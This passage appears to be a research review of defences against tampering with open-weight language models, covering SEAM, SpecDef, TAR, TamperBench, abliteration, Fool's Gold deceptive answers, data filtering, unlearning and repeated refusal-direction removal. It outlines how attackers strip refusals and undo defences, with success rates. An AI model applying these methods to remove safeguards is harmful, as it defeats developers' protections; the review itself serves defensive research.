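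| 2 | 78.5% | 1.5% | 50.2% | 47.7% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 0.0% | 49.1% | 37.3% |
| 4 | 79.6% | 0.0% | 48.8% | 33.7% |
| 5 (strongest) | 77.5% | 0.0% | 48.9% | 26.6% |

Stronger attacks did more damage to the model, as intended. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10% and its ability is above 30%. By that standard, the weakest attack narrowly compromised the SEAM model, though it had much less effect than on the ordinary model. Harmless fine-tuning still worked, with the SEAM model scoring 94.4% on a sentiment task (94.0% for the original) and 17.3% on a mathematics task (18.8% for the original).

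Self-destruction is a limited deterrent because the attacker still has the downloaded file. An attacker who ruins one copy loses the cost of one training run and can start again with different settings. SEAM protects the model only if no affordable settings restore harmful answers without ruining it. Wang and colleagues tried several attacks tailored to the defence, including one that also trained on harmless tasks to preserve ability, and report that SEAM withstood them. They leave stronger attacks of this kind to future work.

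SEAM did much worse in an independent test. Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mostly harmless data with some harmful examples mixed in. The attack succeeded 73.4% of the time against SEAM and 76.6% with no defence. In a similar test by Wang and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, harmfulness reached only 9.5% with SEAM, compared with 76.6% without it. The two teams used different models, judges and data for training the defence, so it is hard to say which difference mattered, but SEAM's protection does not carry over automatically to a new setting.

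Wang and colleagues describe two related methods that trigger the collapse in other ways. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to produce a fixed token. SDD makes high-quality answers less likely during an attack. A 2026 method, Token Buncher, applies the idea to attacks that use reinforcement learning instead of example answers.

### A formal limit on slowing the attack

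Another way to resist fine-tuning is to make it impractically slow. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) developed such a method, SpecDef, and proved that an attacker can undo it and many others like it.

Their argument begins with curvature, which is how sharply the slope of the error changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, a large step overshoots and makes the error worse, so training has to use a low learning rate. For a well-behaved error function, the best method that uses only gradients needs about

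√(2*CD*² / *ε*)

steps, where *C* is the maximum curvature, *D* is the distance to the solution and *ε* is the error that the attacker will tolerate. Raising the curvature a million times multiplies the number of steps by a thousand.

SpecDef raises the curvature without changing what the model does. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by 3. SpecDef would replace this with two operations, multiplying by 3,000,000 and then by 0.000001. The result is the same, but adding 0.000001 to the second number now doubles the output. A training step of normal size therefore changes the model's output too much, while a step small enough to avoid this hardly changes the other weights. In practice, SpecDef does this to the strongest directions of a few weight matrices.

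When Rosati and colleagues used a multiplier of 10,000 on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had lost its knowledge of dangerous biology, every attempt to retrain that knowledge collapsed, whatever the learning rate. Harmful fine-tuning needed a multiplier of a million to collapse every time. The model's scores on ordinary tests moved by at most one point, even with a multiplier of a billion.

SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning too, which is a serious drawback because people often choose open-weight models to adapt them. Rosati and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could merge each pair of operations back into one.

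Hiding the pairs would not solve the problem, because an attacker can split each weight matrix into *k* matrices whose strength is at most *M*^(1/*k*), where *M* is the largest strength in the model's weight matrices. For example, a matrix of strength 1,000,000 can be split into three of strength 100, because 100³ = 1,000,000. Rosati and colleagues prove that this requires at most (*k* − 1)*n* extra layers for a network of *n* layers.

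This favours the attacker. Suppose that training works normally as long as no strength exceeds 100. If the defender raises the strength a thousandfold, from a million to a billion, the attacker must replace each original matrix with five matrices instead of three. The attacker's model is then less than twice as large as it would have been at the lower strength.

Rosati and colleagues tested this on a small model with 360 million parameters. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 made the protected model about four times larger, and undoing one of ten million made it about ten times larger. With the larger multiplier, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases could stop someone with a single small graphics card, but not a well-funded group.

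The theorem applies beyond SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about how networks are built, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, so any defence that works by raising curvature is open to the same attack. They conclude that methods relying only on training dynamics cannot give security against a capable attacker. This may not fully cover SEAM, whose cosine term is meant to damage the model rather than slow the attacker down. The theorem also does not rule out other kinds of defence, and they suggest looking at hardware checks and cryptography.

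They distinguish security from safety, which they define as protection when nobody is trying to break the defence. A defence that a determined attacker could defeat may still keep ordinary users from accidentally removing a model's refusals.

### How small changes overturned early claims

By the end of 2024, Qi and colleagues had shown that RepNoise and TAR were much less durable than their developers had reported. Qi's team tested the published models, mostly with attacks that the developers had claimed the models could resist.

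Researchers tested RepNoise by rerunning the original attack five times with the original code, shuffling the training examples each time but changing nothing else. At two of the learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. The original result was reproducible, but it came from a single fixed order, and an attacker can try several orders and keep the best outcome.

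TAR had the same weakness. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks with five random seeds each, and some runs recovered the suppressed knowledge. Results also changed when they used a different implementation of the same training procedure, slightly changed the attack's settings, or reworded the template for the test questions. They tested only the version of TAR that suppresses knowledge, because the reported benefit for refusal was marginal.

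Qi and colleagues want developers to make narrower claims about such defences, but do not conclude that the defences are worthless. They compare this with how safes are rated. One common rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of ordinary tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover other tools or longer attempts.

TAR's developers narrowed their claim. According to Qi and colleagues, the original paper reported resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

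Rosati and colleagues later found a similar sensitivity to the learning rate. They counted the fine-tuning steps needed to raise a protected model's score on dangerous biology above 60%. At the lowest rate they tried, TAR held the score to about 31% for the full 510 steps. At five times that rate, the attack succeeded in about 126 steps. At ten times the lowest rate, it took 66 steps against TAR, 30 against RepNoise and 20 against an undefended Llama-3.1-8B. All ten earlier defences in the comparison, including the data filtering from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), failed at some learning rate.

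### TamperBench: searching for the best attack

The obvious remedy is to search over attack settings instead of testing a few. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this for 21 open-weight models and nine attacks. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs. An automatic search tried 40 configurations for each pair of model and attack.

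Hossain and colleagues scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. They selected the most harmful configuration in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. This limit makes the result more realistic, because without it the search sometimes chose a model too damaged to be of much use. Under one attack, for example, Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

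Even with the limit, the worst-case harmfulness score exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. Five of these models were versions of Llama-3-8B with published defences, including ReFAT, circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and TAR. Some of these defences were not designed to resist fine-tuning attacks, so their failure is less surprising than TAR's.

TAR lowered the worst-case score the most, by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. This was partly because the TAR model often didn't follow the requested answer format, but it also got more questions wrong. The results also depended on the judge. A second judge rated TAR's average harmfulness after malicious attacks at 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. Since the judges score how specific and convincing an answer is, a less capable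 model may look safer partly because it writes worse answers.

Hossain and colleagues tested seven defences on three models with about 8 billion parameters each. TAR lowered the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. With SDD, a self-degrading method, average harmfulness on two of the models was within 0.04 of its level with no defence.

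Some defences work against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited an attacker to 64 training steps with only 2% harmful data, and tuned the settings of two defences against that attack. One of them, Booster, then lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of both defences. This fits the distinction between safety and security, because a small amount of harmful data could easily end up in an ordinary company's training set.

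Across the field, defences hold up much less well in outside tests than their developers claim. A 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, observed that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best withstood only several hundred steps. Casper also co-wrote *TamperBench*, so the two sources are not fully independent, but the TAR results show the same pattern.

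Most studies test a model only before and after an attack, which can also hide a failure partway through. *TamperTest* instead measures safety and ability throughout the training run. Measuring throughout matters most for self-destructing models, because an attacker can save copies during the run and keep one that has lost its refusals but not yet its abilities.

### Abliteration without any fine-tuning

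The nine attacks in *TamperBench* did not include abliteration, but Kuo and colleagues tried it on versions of Llama-3.1-8B protected with SEAM and TAR. The table gives the attack success rates from their main comparison, on three sets of harmful requests.

| Test set | No defence, edited | SEAM, unedited | SEAM, edited | TAR, unedited | TAR, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 85% | 2% | 73% | 5% | 26% |
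| AdvBench | 97% | 0% | 96% | 4% | 62% |
| HarmBench | 97% | 1% | 93% | 29% | 33% |

SEAM offered almost no protection on two of the three sets. TAR did better, although on HarmBench the model defended with TAR answered 29% of harmful requests before any attack, compared with 7% for the undefended model.

These rates are for a persistent attacker, since Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 different edits to each model and counted a request as answered if any edited version gave a harmful reply. Someone who downloads one stripped copy gets only one edit, so they also tested a single edit, chosen in advance using separate requests. With SEAM, it succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests, but only 8% of HarmBench requests. Five edits chosen this way reached 90% on HarmBench, so the low figure probably reflects an unlucky choice of edit more than real resistance.

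The figures for TAR are less certain because the paper gives more than one set. In the main table, the full search succeeded on 62% of AdvBench requests and 33% of HarmBench requests, but a later table on smaller searches lists its success rates as 68% and 77%. In that later table, the best single edit succeeded on 6% of BeaverTails requests, 30% of AdvBench requests and 40% of HarmBench requests. In the comparison with fine-tuning, abliteration succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails requests, compared with 26% in the main table, but that experiment used a different judge and set-up. Abliteration clearly weakens TAR, but giving a single percentage for the effect would be misleading.

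SEAM's self-destruction did not protect it from abliteration. After one edit, the SEAM model's general knowledge score fell from 63.0% to 61.5%, about as much as the undefended model's. This is expected given SEAM's loss, because the damage comes from taking steps along the harmful gradient, and abliteration takes none.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning only partly measures tamper resistance, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources. Kuo and colleagues found, for example, that prefilling alone raised the attack success rate on a small Qwen model protected with SEAM from 1% to 34%, but had no such effect on the same model without SEAM.

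Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR holds up better because its simulated attacks suppress harmful behaviour more strongly. They also found that its internal activity for harmful and harmless requests remained more distinct after abliteration. But their TAR model scored 47.4% on general knowledge, against 68.0% for the undefended model, so some of its apparent resistance may come from being less capable overall.

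## Limiting what an attacker gains once refusal is gone

Removing refusal leaves a model's knowledge intact, so some defences are designed to make the model less useful once refusal is gone. Fool's Gold, the deception method that Russinovich developed at Microsoft, trains a model to give fluent but wrong answers if its refusal is removed. Filtering the pretraining data keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, and unlearning is meant to remove it after pretraining.

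### Training a stripped model to give wrong answers

Fool's Gold is based on honeypots, decoy systems that security teams set up for intruders to break into. It does nothing to prevent abliteration, and the released model behaves normally until someone removes its refusals.

Most of the training data comes from the model itself:

1. Collect hazardous requests that the original model always refuses.
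2. Strip a copy of the model and record its answers to those requests.
3. Have the stripped copy rewrite each answer so that one critical detail is wrong while the tone, format and other details stay the same.

The training must then tie these false answers to the stripped state, so that ordinary users never see them. While the model trains on them, the method simulates abliteration by projecting the refusal direction out of its activity. It re-estimates the direction every 100 steps. The first stage of training minimises

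*L* = *D*(*A*(*θ*)) + *R*(*θ*) + 2*K*(*θ*)

where *θ* stands for the model's weights and *A*(*θ*) is the model under the simulated edit. *D* is low when the edited model gives the false answers. *R* is low when the unedited model still gives its original refusals, and *K* is the KL divergence between the unedited model and the original on harmless requests. Muhamed and colleagues' decoy method also trains under a simulated edit, but it does so to preserve refusal.

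After 300 steps, the stripped model sometimes gives false answers, but it still uses its real knowledge to give many correct ones. In a second stage, the stripped model generates 16 answers to each request, and a judge sorts them into flawed and usable. Preference training then makes the flawed answers more likely than the usable ones. Both stages are necessary. When Russinovich skipped the first, only 4.7% of answers had fatal flaws, against about 3% with no defence.

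### The marker experiment

Russinovich tested whether the simulated edit is what ties a behaviour to the removal of refusal. He trained two versions of Qwen3-14B to begin their replies with a harmless marker word. Both had the same constraints on their unedited behaviour, but only one learned the marker under a simulated edit. He then abliterated both and measured how likely each was to open with the marker on 101 new prompts, averaging over three training runs.

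| Marker training | Probability of marker before abliteration | Probability of marker after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Under a simulated edit | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| Without a simulated edit | 78.31% | 0.14% |

Abliteration switched the marker on in one version and off in the other. He derived the real edit separately from the one simulated in training, so the behaviour does not depend on the attacker repeating that exact edit. But a fixed word is much easier to learn than a convincing false answer to a new question, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the defence as a whole.

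### How often the answers were wrong

The main test covered eight models from five families, using chemical and biological requests not used in training. Russinovich ran a new attack on each defended model and counted an attack only if the model then refused at most 20% of harmful requests and gave real harmful answers. A language model judged the answers and recorded a fatal flaw if a procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why.

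| Model | Answers with fatal flaws, no defence | Answers with fatal flaws, Fool's Gold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.8% | 85.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.9% | 65.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6% | 20.2% |

Seven of the eight models passed the preset threshold of 40%. In those seven, 51–90% of answers had fatal flaws, 27 to 84 percentage points more than without the defence. Before any attack, the defended models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and none lost more than two points on a mathematics test.

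The judge probably makes the defence look better than it is. A domain expert who did not know the judge's verdicts confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws, but also found flaws in 40% of the answers that the judge had passed. Of the answers the expert found flawed, the judge missed 17 of 22 from undefended models but only 6 of 39 from defended ones. Russinovich estimates that correcting for the judge's errors would roughly halve the improvement.

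Wrong answers hinder an attacker more when it takes more time and money to find out which ones are wrong. Suppose the only way to check an answer is to act on it, and every answer without a fatal flaw works. By the judge's figures, the attacker would then need about ten attempts on average with the defended Qwen3-14B (1 ÷ 0.101), two with the defended Qwen3.5-27B, and 1.2 with an undefended Qwen3-14B. Having to attempt a long and expensive procedure ten times could deter an attacker, but having to attempt it twice probably would not.

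### Ways to recover correct answers

An attacker can also combine many answers to the same question. This recovered few correct procedures from Qwen3-14B, but combining 64 answers gave a fully correct procedure for 25% of requests on Gemma-4-31B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. The method works when the true detail recurs and the false ones vary. The defended Qwen3-14B tends to repeat the same falsehoods, so a vote among its answers often selects them. In a larger test on that model, an attacker who trusted only clear majorities would have accepted 15 procedures, 10 of which contained a false critical detail.

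Further training helps an attacker only if it adds new information. Russinovich first tried reinforcement learning that rewarded Qwen3-14B for complying. Between 53% and 63% of its answers to new requests still had fatal flaws, because the reward did not depend on whether an answer was true. Fine-tuning on correct but harmless text cut the flaw rate from 83% to 42%, but it did so by making the answers vaguer. The share of critical details the model got right stayed at 16%, compared with 52% for an undefended model.

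Fine-tuning on hazardous answers from a different stripped model worked much better, reducing the flaw rate to 30% and raising the share of correct details to 38%. Training on falsified versions of the same answers left the flaw rate at 87%, so the improvement came from the information in the data. An attacker who has another model with the same knowledge can therefore repair much of the damage, or use the other model instead. This is a broader form of the problem with public clean copies, which defeat the defence completely. Fool's Gold is most useful for knowledge that no other available model has.

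The defence also does nothing when someone gets past refusal without editing the model. Russinovich used jailbreak prompts on the unedited, defended Qwen3-14B and found fatal flaws in 18.6% of its answers, about the same as for the original model. The defence is designed this way because false answers from the released model could reach ordinary users. But this means it only helps if the model also resists jailbreak prompts.

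### Harm from the wrong answers themselves

A falsified chemical procedure that fails might still injure the person following it or people nearby. In an audit, 6.9% of the answers from defended models whose refusal had been removed could have made the procedure more hazardous, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models.

The victims may be people who only wanted fewer needless refusals and did not know their copy came from a defended model. The false answers can also spread to legitimate topics. Even before an attack, the defended gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong answers to harmless questions on laboratory protocols about five percentage points more often than the original.

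Russinovich has not released any of the defended models. He writes that a release would need a notice warning users that altered copies may confidently state falsehoods. The notice would also alert attackers, so the defence has to work against people who know about it. He acknowledges that someone could use the same method to hide misleading behaviour in a model for other purposes.

### Filtering the pretraining data

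If a model never learned dangerous information, an attacker who removes its refusals can't extract that information from it. *Deep Ignorance*, a study by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. All the models had the same design and were trained on 550 billion tokens of text, but for some of them the text excluded documents on dangerous biology.

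The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strong version removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total. The weak version did the same for most of training, but in the final phase it passed flagged documents to a trained classifier, which kept those it rated harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

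Always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio, the usual multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, scores 46%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. To measure what the models had failed to learn, the researchers therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question, nearly a third of the test. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered ones about 34%. In a harder format that did not show the options together, the filtered models scored close to chance. Filtering barely changed the models' general ability.

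The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biology text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breakers.

But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breakers made the models worse at using it, so they complement filtering. However, no combination of the two withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. *Deep Ignorance* points out that anyone who can find such a text could also read it without the model. The model could still help a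 reader who would not understand the text alone.

The team also tried adding false biology documents to the training data, an idea similar to Fool's Gold, but found no convincing benefit over filtering. The documents sometimes raised test scores, perhaps because they made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess well. Fool's Gold may have worked better because it trains the model on its own false answers, in the state where it is meant to use them.

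### The cost of putting the knowledge back

Ten thousand training steps is a long attack for this field, but an inexpensive one. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost an attacker who already had suitable data less than $100 in computing. The researchers' own contract for the pretraining runs came to $476,000.

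The data may be the larger obstacle. *Deep Ignorance* notes that the WMDP tests and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and that a truly dangerous collection would take rarer expertise to produce. This argument is weaker when the missing data is easy to collect.

Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and developers of several biological models already leave out viral data as a safeguard. To test this kind of filtering, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins, and measured how well they predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew, the correlation between predicted and measured effects in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter but by only 0.071 with it, so filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models. On other proteins,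 the filtered and unfiltered models improved equally.

Fine-tuning on the protein sequences that had been filtered out restored almost all of the lost performance. The cost rose with model size but was at most about $80 even for the largest model. Knowledge about weapons may be harder to restore, because protein sequences come in a standard form while practical expertise is scattered and often unwritten. Still, the result shows that filtering gives little protection once an attacker has the right data.

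### Whether ignorance makes recovery slow

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that a model that lacks some knowledge is not necessarily slow to learn it. They measure what a model retains by mutual information, which is zero when one quantity reveals nothing about another, and their result holds even when mutual information is zero.

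A tiny model shows why. Its input *x* is either 1 or −1, the correct output is also *x*, and the model computes *ax*. The released model has *a* = 0, so its output is always zero and reveals nothing about the answer. Its error is ½(*a* − 1)², and the gradient at *a* = 0 is −1. One training step with a learning rate of 1 gives

*a* ← 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1

and the model is now perfect. It contained no information about the answer but was built in a way that made the answer easy to learn. A filtered language model might be in a similar position if the permitted text has taught it most of what it needs to understand the rest.

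Rosati and colleagues then tested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. SpecDef had already shown that rewriting a model's weights can change how it responds to training without changing its outputs. The team used a rewrite of this kind that took little compute to make the filtered model learn faster and the unfiltered one more slowly. The table shows accuracy after 293 steps of fine-tuning.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
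|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once an attacker can rewrite the weights. The results do not quite establish this. The rewritten filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one on new questions, though this gap is uncertain with only three runs per model. The researchers also rewrote only the filtered model in this comparison to learn faster, and a similar rewrite might speed up the unfiltered model too. But the experiment shows that the number of steps an attack takes is a poor measure of how much a model is missing. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can still be useful, but not as a guarantee.

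### Suppressing knowledge after or during pretraining

Unlike filtering, unlearning could protect models already trained on unfiltered data. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that its internal activity on dangerous text moves towards a random vector while its activity on other text stays the same.

Unlearning has a poor record. Maiwald and colleagues cite several studies in which a jailbreak or a few hundred steps of fine-tuning restored the lost ability. A likely reason, given in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), is that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and it is hard to remove or change afterwards. RMU redirects the activity that leads to an answer, but the knowledge may survive elsewhere in the weights.

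Slow relearning can be a misleading sign that a skill was thoroughly removed. Rosati and colleagues removed a skill from a very small language model and found that relearning it took about 250 steps, compared with 75 for a model that had never learned it. But in one run, rewriting the weights without changing the outputs cut the relearning time from 280 steps to 25.

Suppression may work better during pretraining, while the model's knowledge is still forming. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them to push the model away from medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, DETER takes one on medical text that moves the weights along the gradient instead of against it. In simplified form, this step is

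*θ* ← *θ* + *cη* *g*ₘ

Here *g*ₘ is the gradient of the error on medical text, *η* is the learning rate and *c* sets the suppression strength. The step makes the model worse at predicting medical text, and the ordinary steps in between repair most of the other damage.

Glarou and Jaggi counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows this number as a multiple of the number needed after document filtering alone. Token filtering hides individual medical words instead of removing whole documents. The RMU models were also trained on filtered data.

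| Parameters | RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3× | 1.3× | 3.1× |
| 224 million | 1.4× | 1.5× | 4.1× |
| 521 million | 1.4× | 1.5× | 13.5× |
| 1.03 billion | 1.5× | 2.2× | 20.4× |

DETER's advantage grew with model size, while RMU added little at any size. As a side effect, the largest model became only slightly worse at predicting general text, though it lost some ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

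In absolute terms the protection is small. The largest model needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, about twenty times the 0.1 million needed with filtering alone, but only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion it had seen in pretraining. Both figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because predicting medical text is easier to relearn than answering expert questions. On medical questions, the DETER model was still behind the filtered one at the end of a longer attack, but no longer behind the model with token filtering.

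### Which harms these methods can cover

Filtering and Fool's Gold both work best when the harm depends on specific facts. Making a chemical weapon, for example, requires exact technical information that appears in few documents, so a developer can leave those documents out of the training data or train the model to get the details wrong. Both methods help less against threats and fraudulent emails, which require only fluent writing, because a model learns to write fluently from almost all of its training text.

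*Deep Ignorance* describes this as a difference between knowledge and propensities, such as a tendency to produce abuse or comply with harmful requests. The paper examined two chat models with 1.7 billion parameters, one of them trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, but much more vulnerable to prompts that included examples of the model complying.

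Other researchers had seen similar results and suggested that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this may be true of propensities but not of precise knowledge. That would explain why filtering worked for biology and not for toxicity, although the evidence on propensities comes from small models.

Fool's Gold has a similar limit. Its training covered only chemical, biological and related weapons, but the false answers spread to other harmful tasks that involve a procedure. On one set of these tasks, Russinovich found fatal flaws in 84% of the defended Qwen3-14B's answers and 21% of the undefended model's, after correcting for off-topic answers. The defense did not affect answers to requests for persuasive writing, because these have no critical detail to falsify.

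Hacking probably falls between the two. It takes specialised knowledge, but much of that knowledge is also useful to programmers and those who defend computer systems, so a filter would remove a lot of useful material. Wrong answers are also less of a deterrent, because an attacker can run code and see at once whether it works. The deception depends on answers being hard to check, and laboratory procedures are much harder to check than code.

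### Safety pretraining under abliteration

For fraud, abuse and other harms that need only general ability, the model still has to refuse. Safety pretraining tries to make refusal more durable by changing what the model reads from the start. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested six versions of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open-weight model, whose training data combined up to four measures:

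- keeping only text that a classifier rated as safe
- rewriting unsafe text as educational or cautionary material
- attaching tags that mark harmful content
- adding conversations in which the model refuses

Agnihotri and colleagues gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, before and after removing a direction from its internal activity as it ran. The versions trained on unfiltered text or on safe text alone lost many of their refusals. So did the version that added only rewritten text, even though it had refused more harmful requests than any other version before the edit. Versions that also had tags or refusal conversations kept more of their refusals, and the version with all four measures changed least. The researchers infer that combining measures spreads the safety signal over more of the model's internal activity.

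The edit may have been too weak to support that conclusion. Qwen3-14B, which they tested for comparison, lost no refusals, while Russinovich left the same model refusing at most 20% of harmful requests. Their method may explain the difference. Before looking for a direction, it subtracts each group's average activity from the activity for each request in that group. This cancels the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, which is what Arditi and colleagues' method measures. The direction they removed may therefore have had little to do with refusal in some of the models.

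The study also counted refusals without checking whether the other answers were harmful, and its 50 requests were too few to distinguish versions with similar scores. *Deep Ignorance* tested two chat models from the same safety-pretraining project and found that the filtered data gave only slight protection against fine-tuning. Combining several measures during pretraining may make refusal harder to remove, but so far the evidence is limited to one small model and an edit that failed on another model whose refusals are known to be easy to remove.

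## Whether published defences hold under stronger attacks

Most evidence for defences against weight editing comes from the teams that designed them. Brugere and colleagues found that earlier papers on such defences each used at most one kind of abliteration and at most five models. Two larger comparisons from 2026, one by Muhamed and colleagues and the other by Brugere and colleagues, use stronger attacks. Each team also built one of the defences it compared.

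### The precedent of image classifiers

Changing an image in ways people can't see may cause a classifier to mislabel it. Attackers create these altered images, called adversarial examples, by calculating how each pixel affects the classifier's error (the gradient) and adjusting the pixels to increase that error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them relied on making the gradient useless, so the usual attacks could not find adversarial examples that still existed. Attacks that allowed for this broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

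One of the broken defences converted the brightness of each pixel into a row of on-off switches, which have no useful gradient because they jump between settings. The developers combined the switches with training on adversarial examples and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues calculated the gradient from a smooth approximation of the switches, and accuracy fell to 30%. Models given the same kind of training without the switches keep about 50% accuracy under attack.

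Another team's defence resized and padded each image at random. The team called an attack covering more of the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over those choices, which cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The two defences that held up both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and their accuracy under attack was only 47% and 15%.

Like the broken defences, DDO, AMRA and *Bait-and-Recover* interfere with the measurement that an attacker uses to remove refusal, but leave the model able to give harmful answers. This similarity does not prove that they will fail, but it is a good reason to test them with attacks that do not depend on that measurement.

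The same pattern appears in research on language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks failed against more than 95% of the adapted ones. All these attacks changed only the text that the model received, whereas someone who holds the weights can also change the model itself.

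### Seven defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Muhamed and colleagues compared DDO with six trained defences, using the protected models that other researchers had published. Besides methods already described, they included Triplet, which trains the model so that its activity on harmful requests moves towards its activity when refusing and away from its activity when complying. Triplet-Adv adds disturbances to the model's activity during this training.

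The standard edit in the table removes a newly estimated direction at every layer. For Heretic, Muhamed and colleagues ran 200 trial edits on each model and reported the one with the highest attack success rate. The last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that each model fully answered before any attack.

| Defence | Attack success, standard edit | Attack success, Heretic | Harmless requests answered |
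|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 91.6% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| LAT | 6.8% | 82.3% | 20.8% |
| Triplet-Adv | 7.7% | 30.0% | 96.8% |
| Triplet | 18.1% | 0.0% | 98.0% |

ReFAT and LAT look strong against the standard edit but give almost no protection against Heretic. Models trained with them also refuse many harmless requests.

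RepBend held up best. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that its training spreads refusal over many weights, which makes it hard to edit out, but they did not test this explanation. Triplet's result of zero is less certain, because the chosen edit substantially changed the model's ordinary output, so the attack may have failed because it damaged the model.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried to strengthen DDO by adding protection in weights that Heretic does not edit. This made the defence weaker, even though they knew which weights the attack would change. Heretic's success rate was 58.7%, far higher than against DDO alone.

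### Removing the direction repeatedly

Muhamed and colleagues' adaptive attack estimates a direction, removes it, and then estimates another on the modified model. It repeats this up to eight times, and each round takes about two minutes on one graphics processor. The attacker can stop after any round, so the relevant result is the highest success rate across rounds.

The table compares the first round with the most successful one. Quality is the model's conversation score out of ten at that point.

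| Defence | Success after round 1 | Quality after round 1 | Highest success | Round | Quality at that round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 7.47 | 73% | 1 | 7.47 |
| RepBend | 4% | 4.00 | 58% | 7 | 6.62 |
| ReFAT | 3% | 2.46 | 60% | 7 | 3.46 |
| DDO, eight groups | 0% | 7.96 | 65% | 5 | 6.17 |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 5.40 | 75% | 3 | 7.11 |

Every defence eventually let through more than half of the requests. Circuit breakers delayed the attacker by only two rounds. After that, the attacker's model was about as compliant as the undefended one and nearly as capable.

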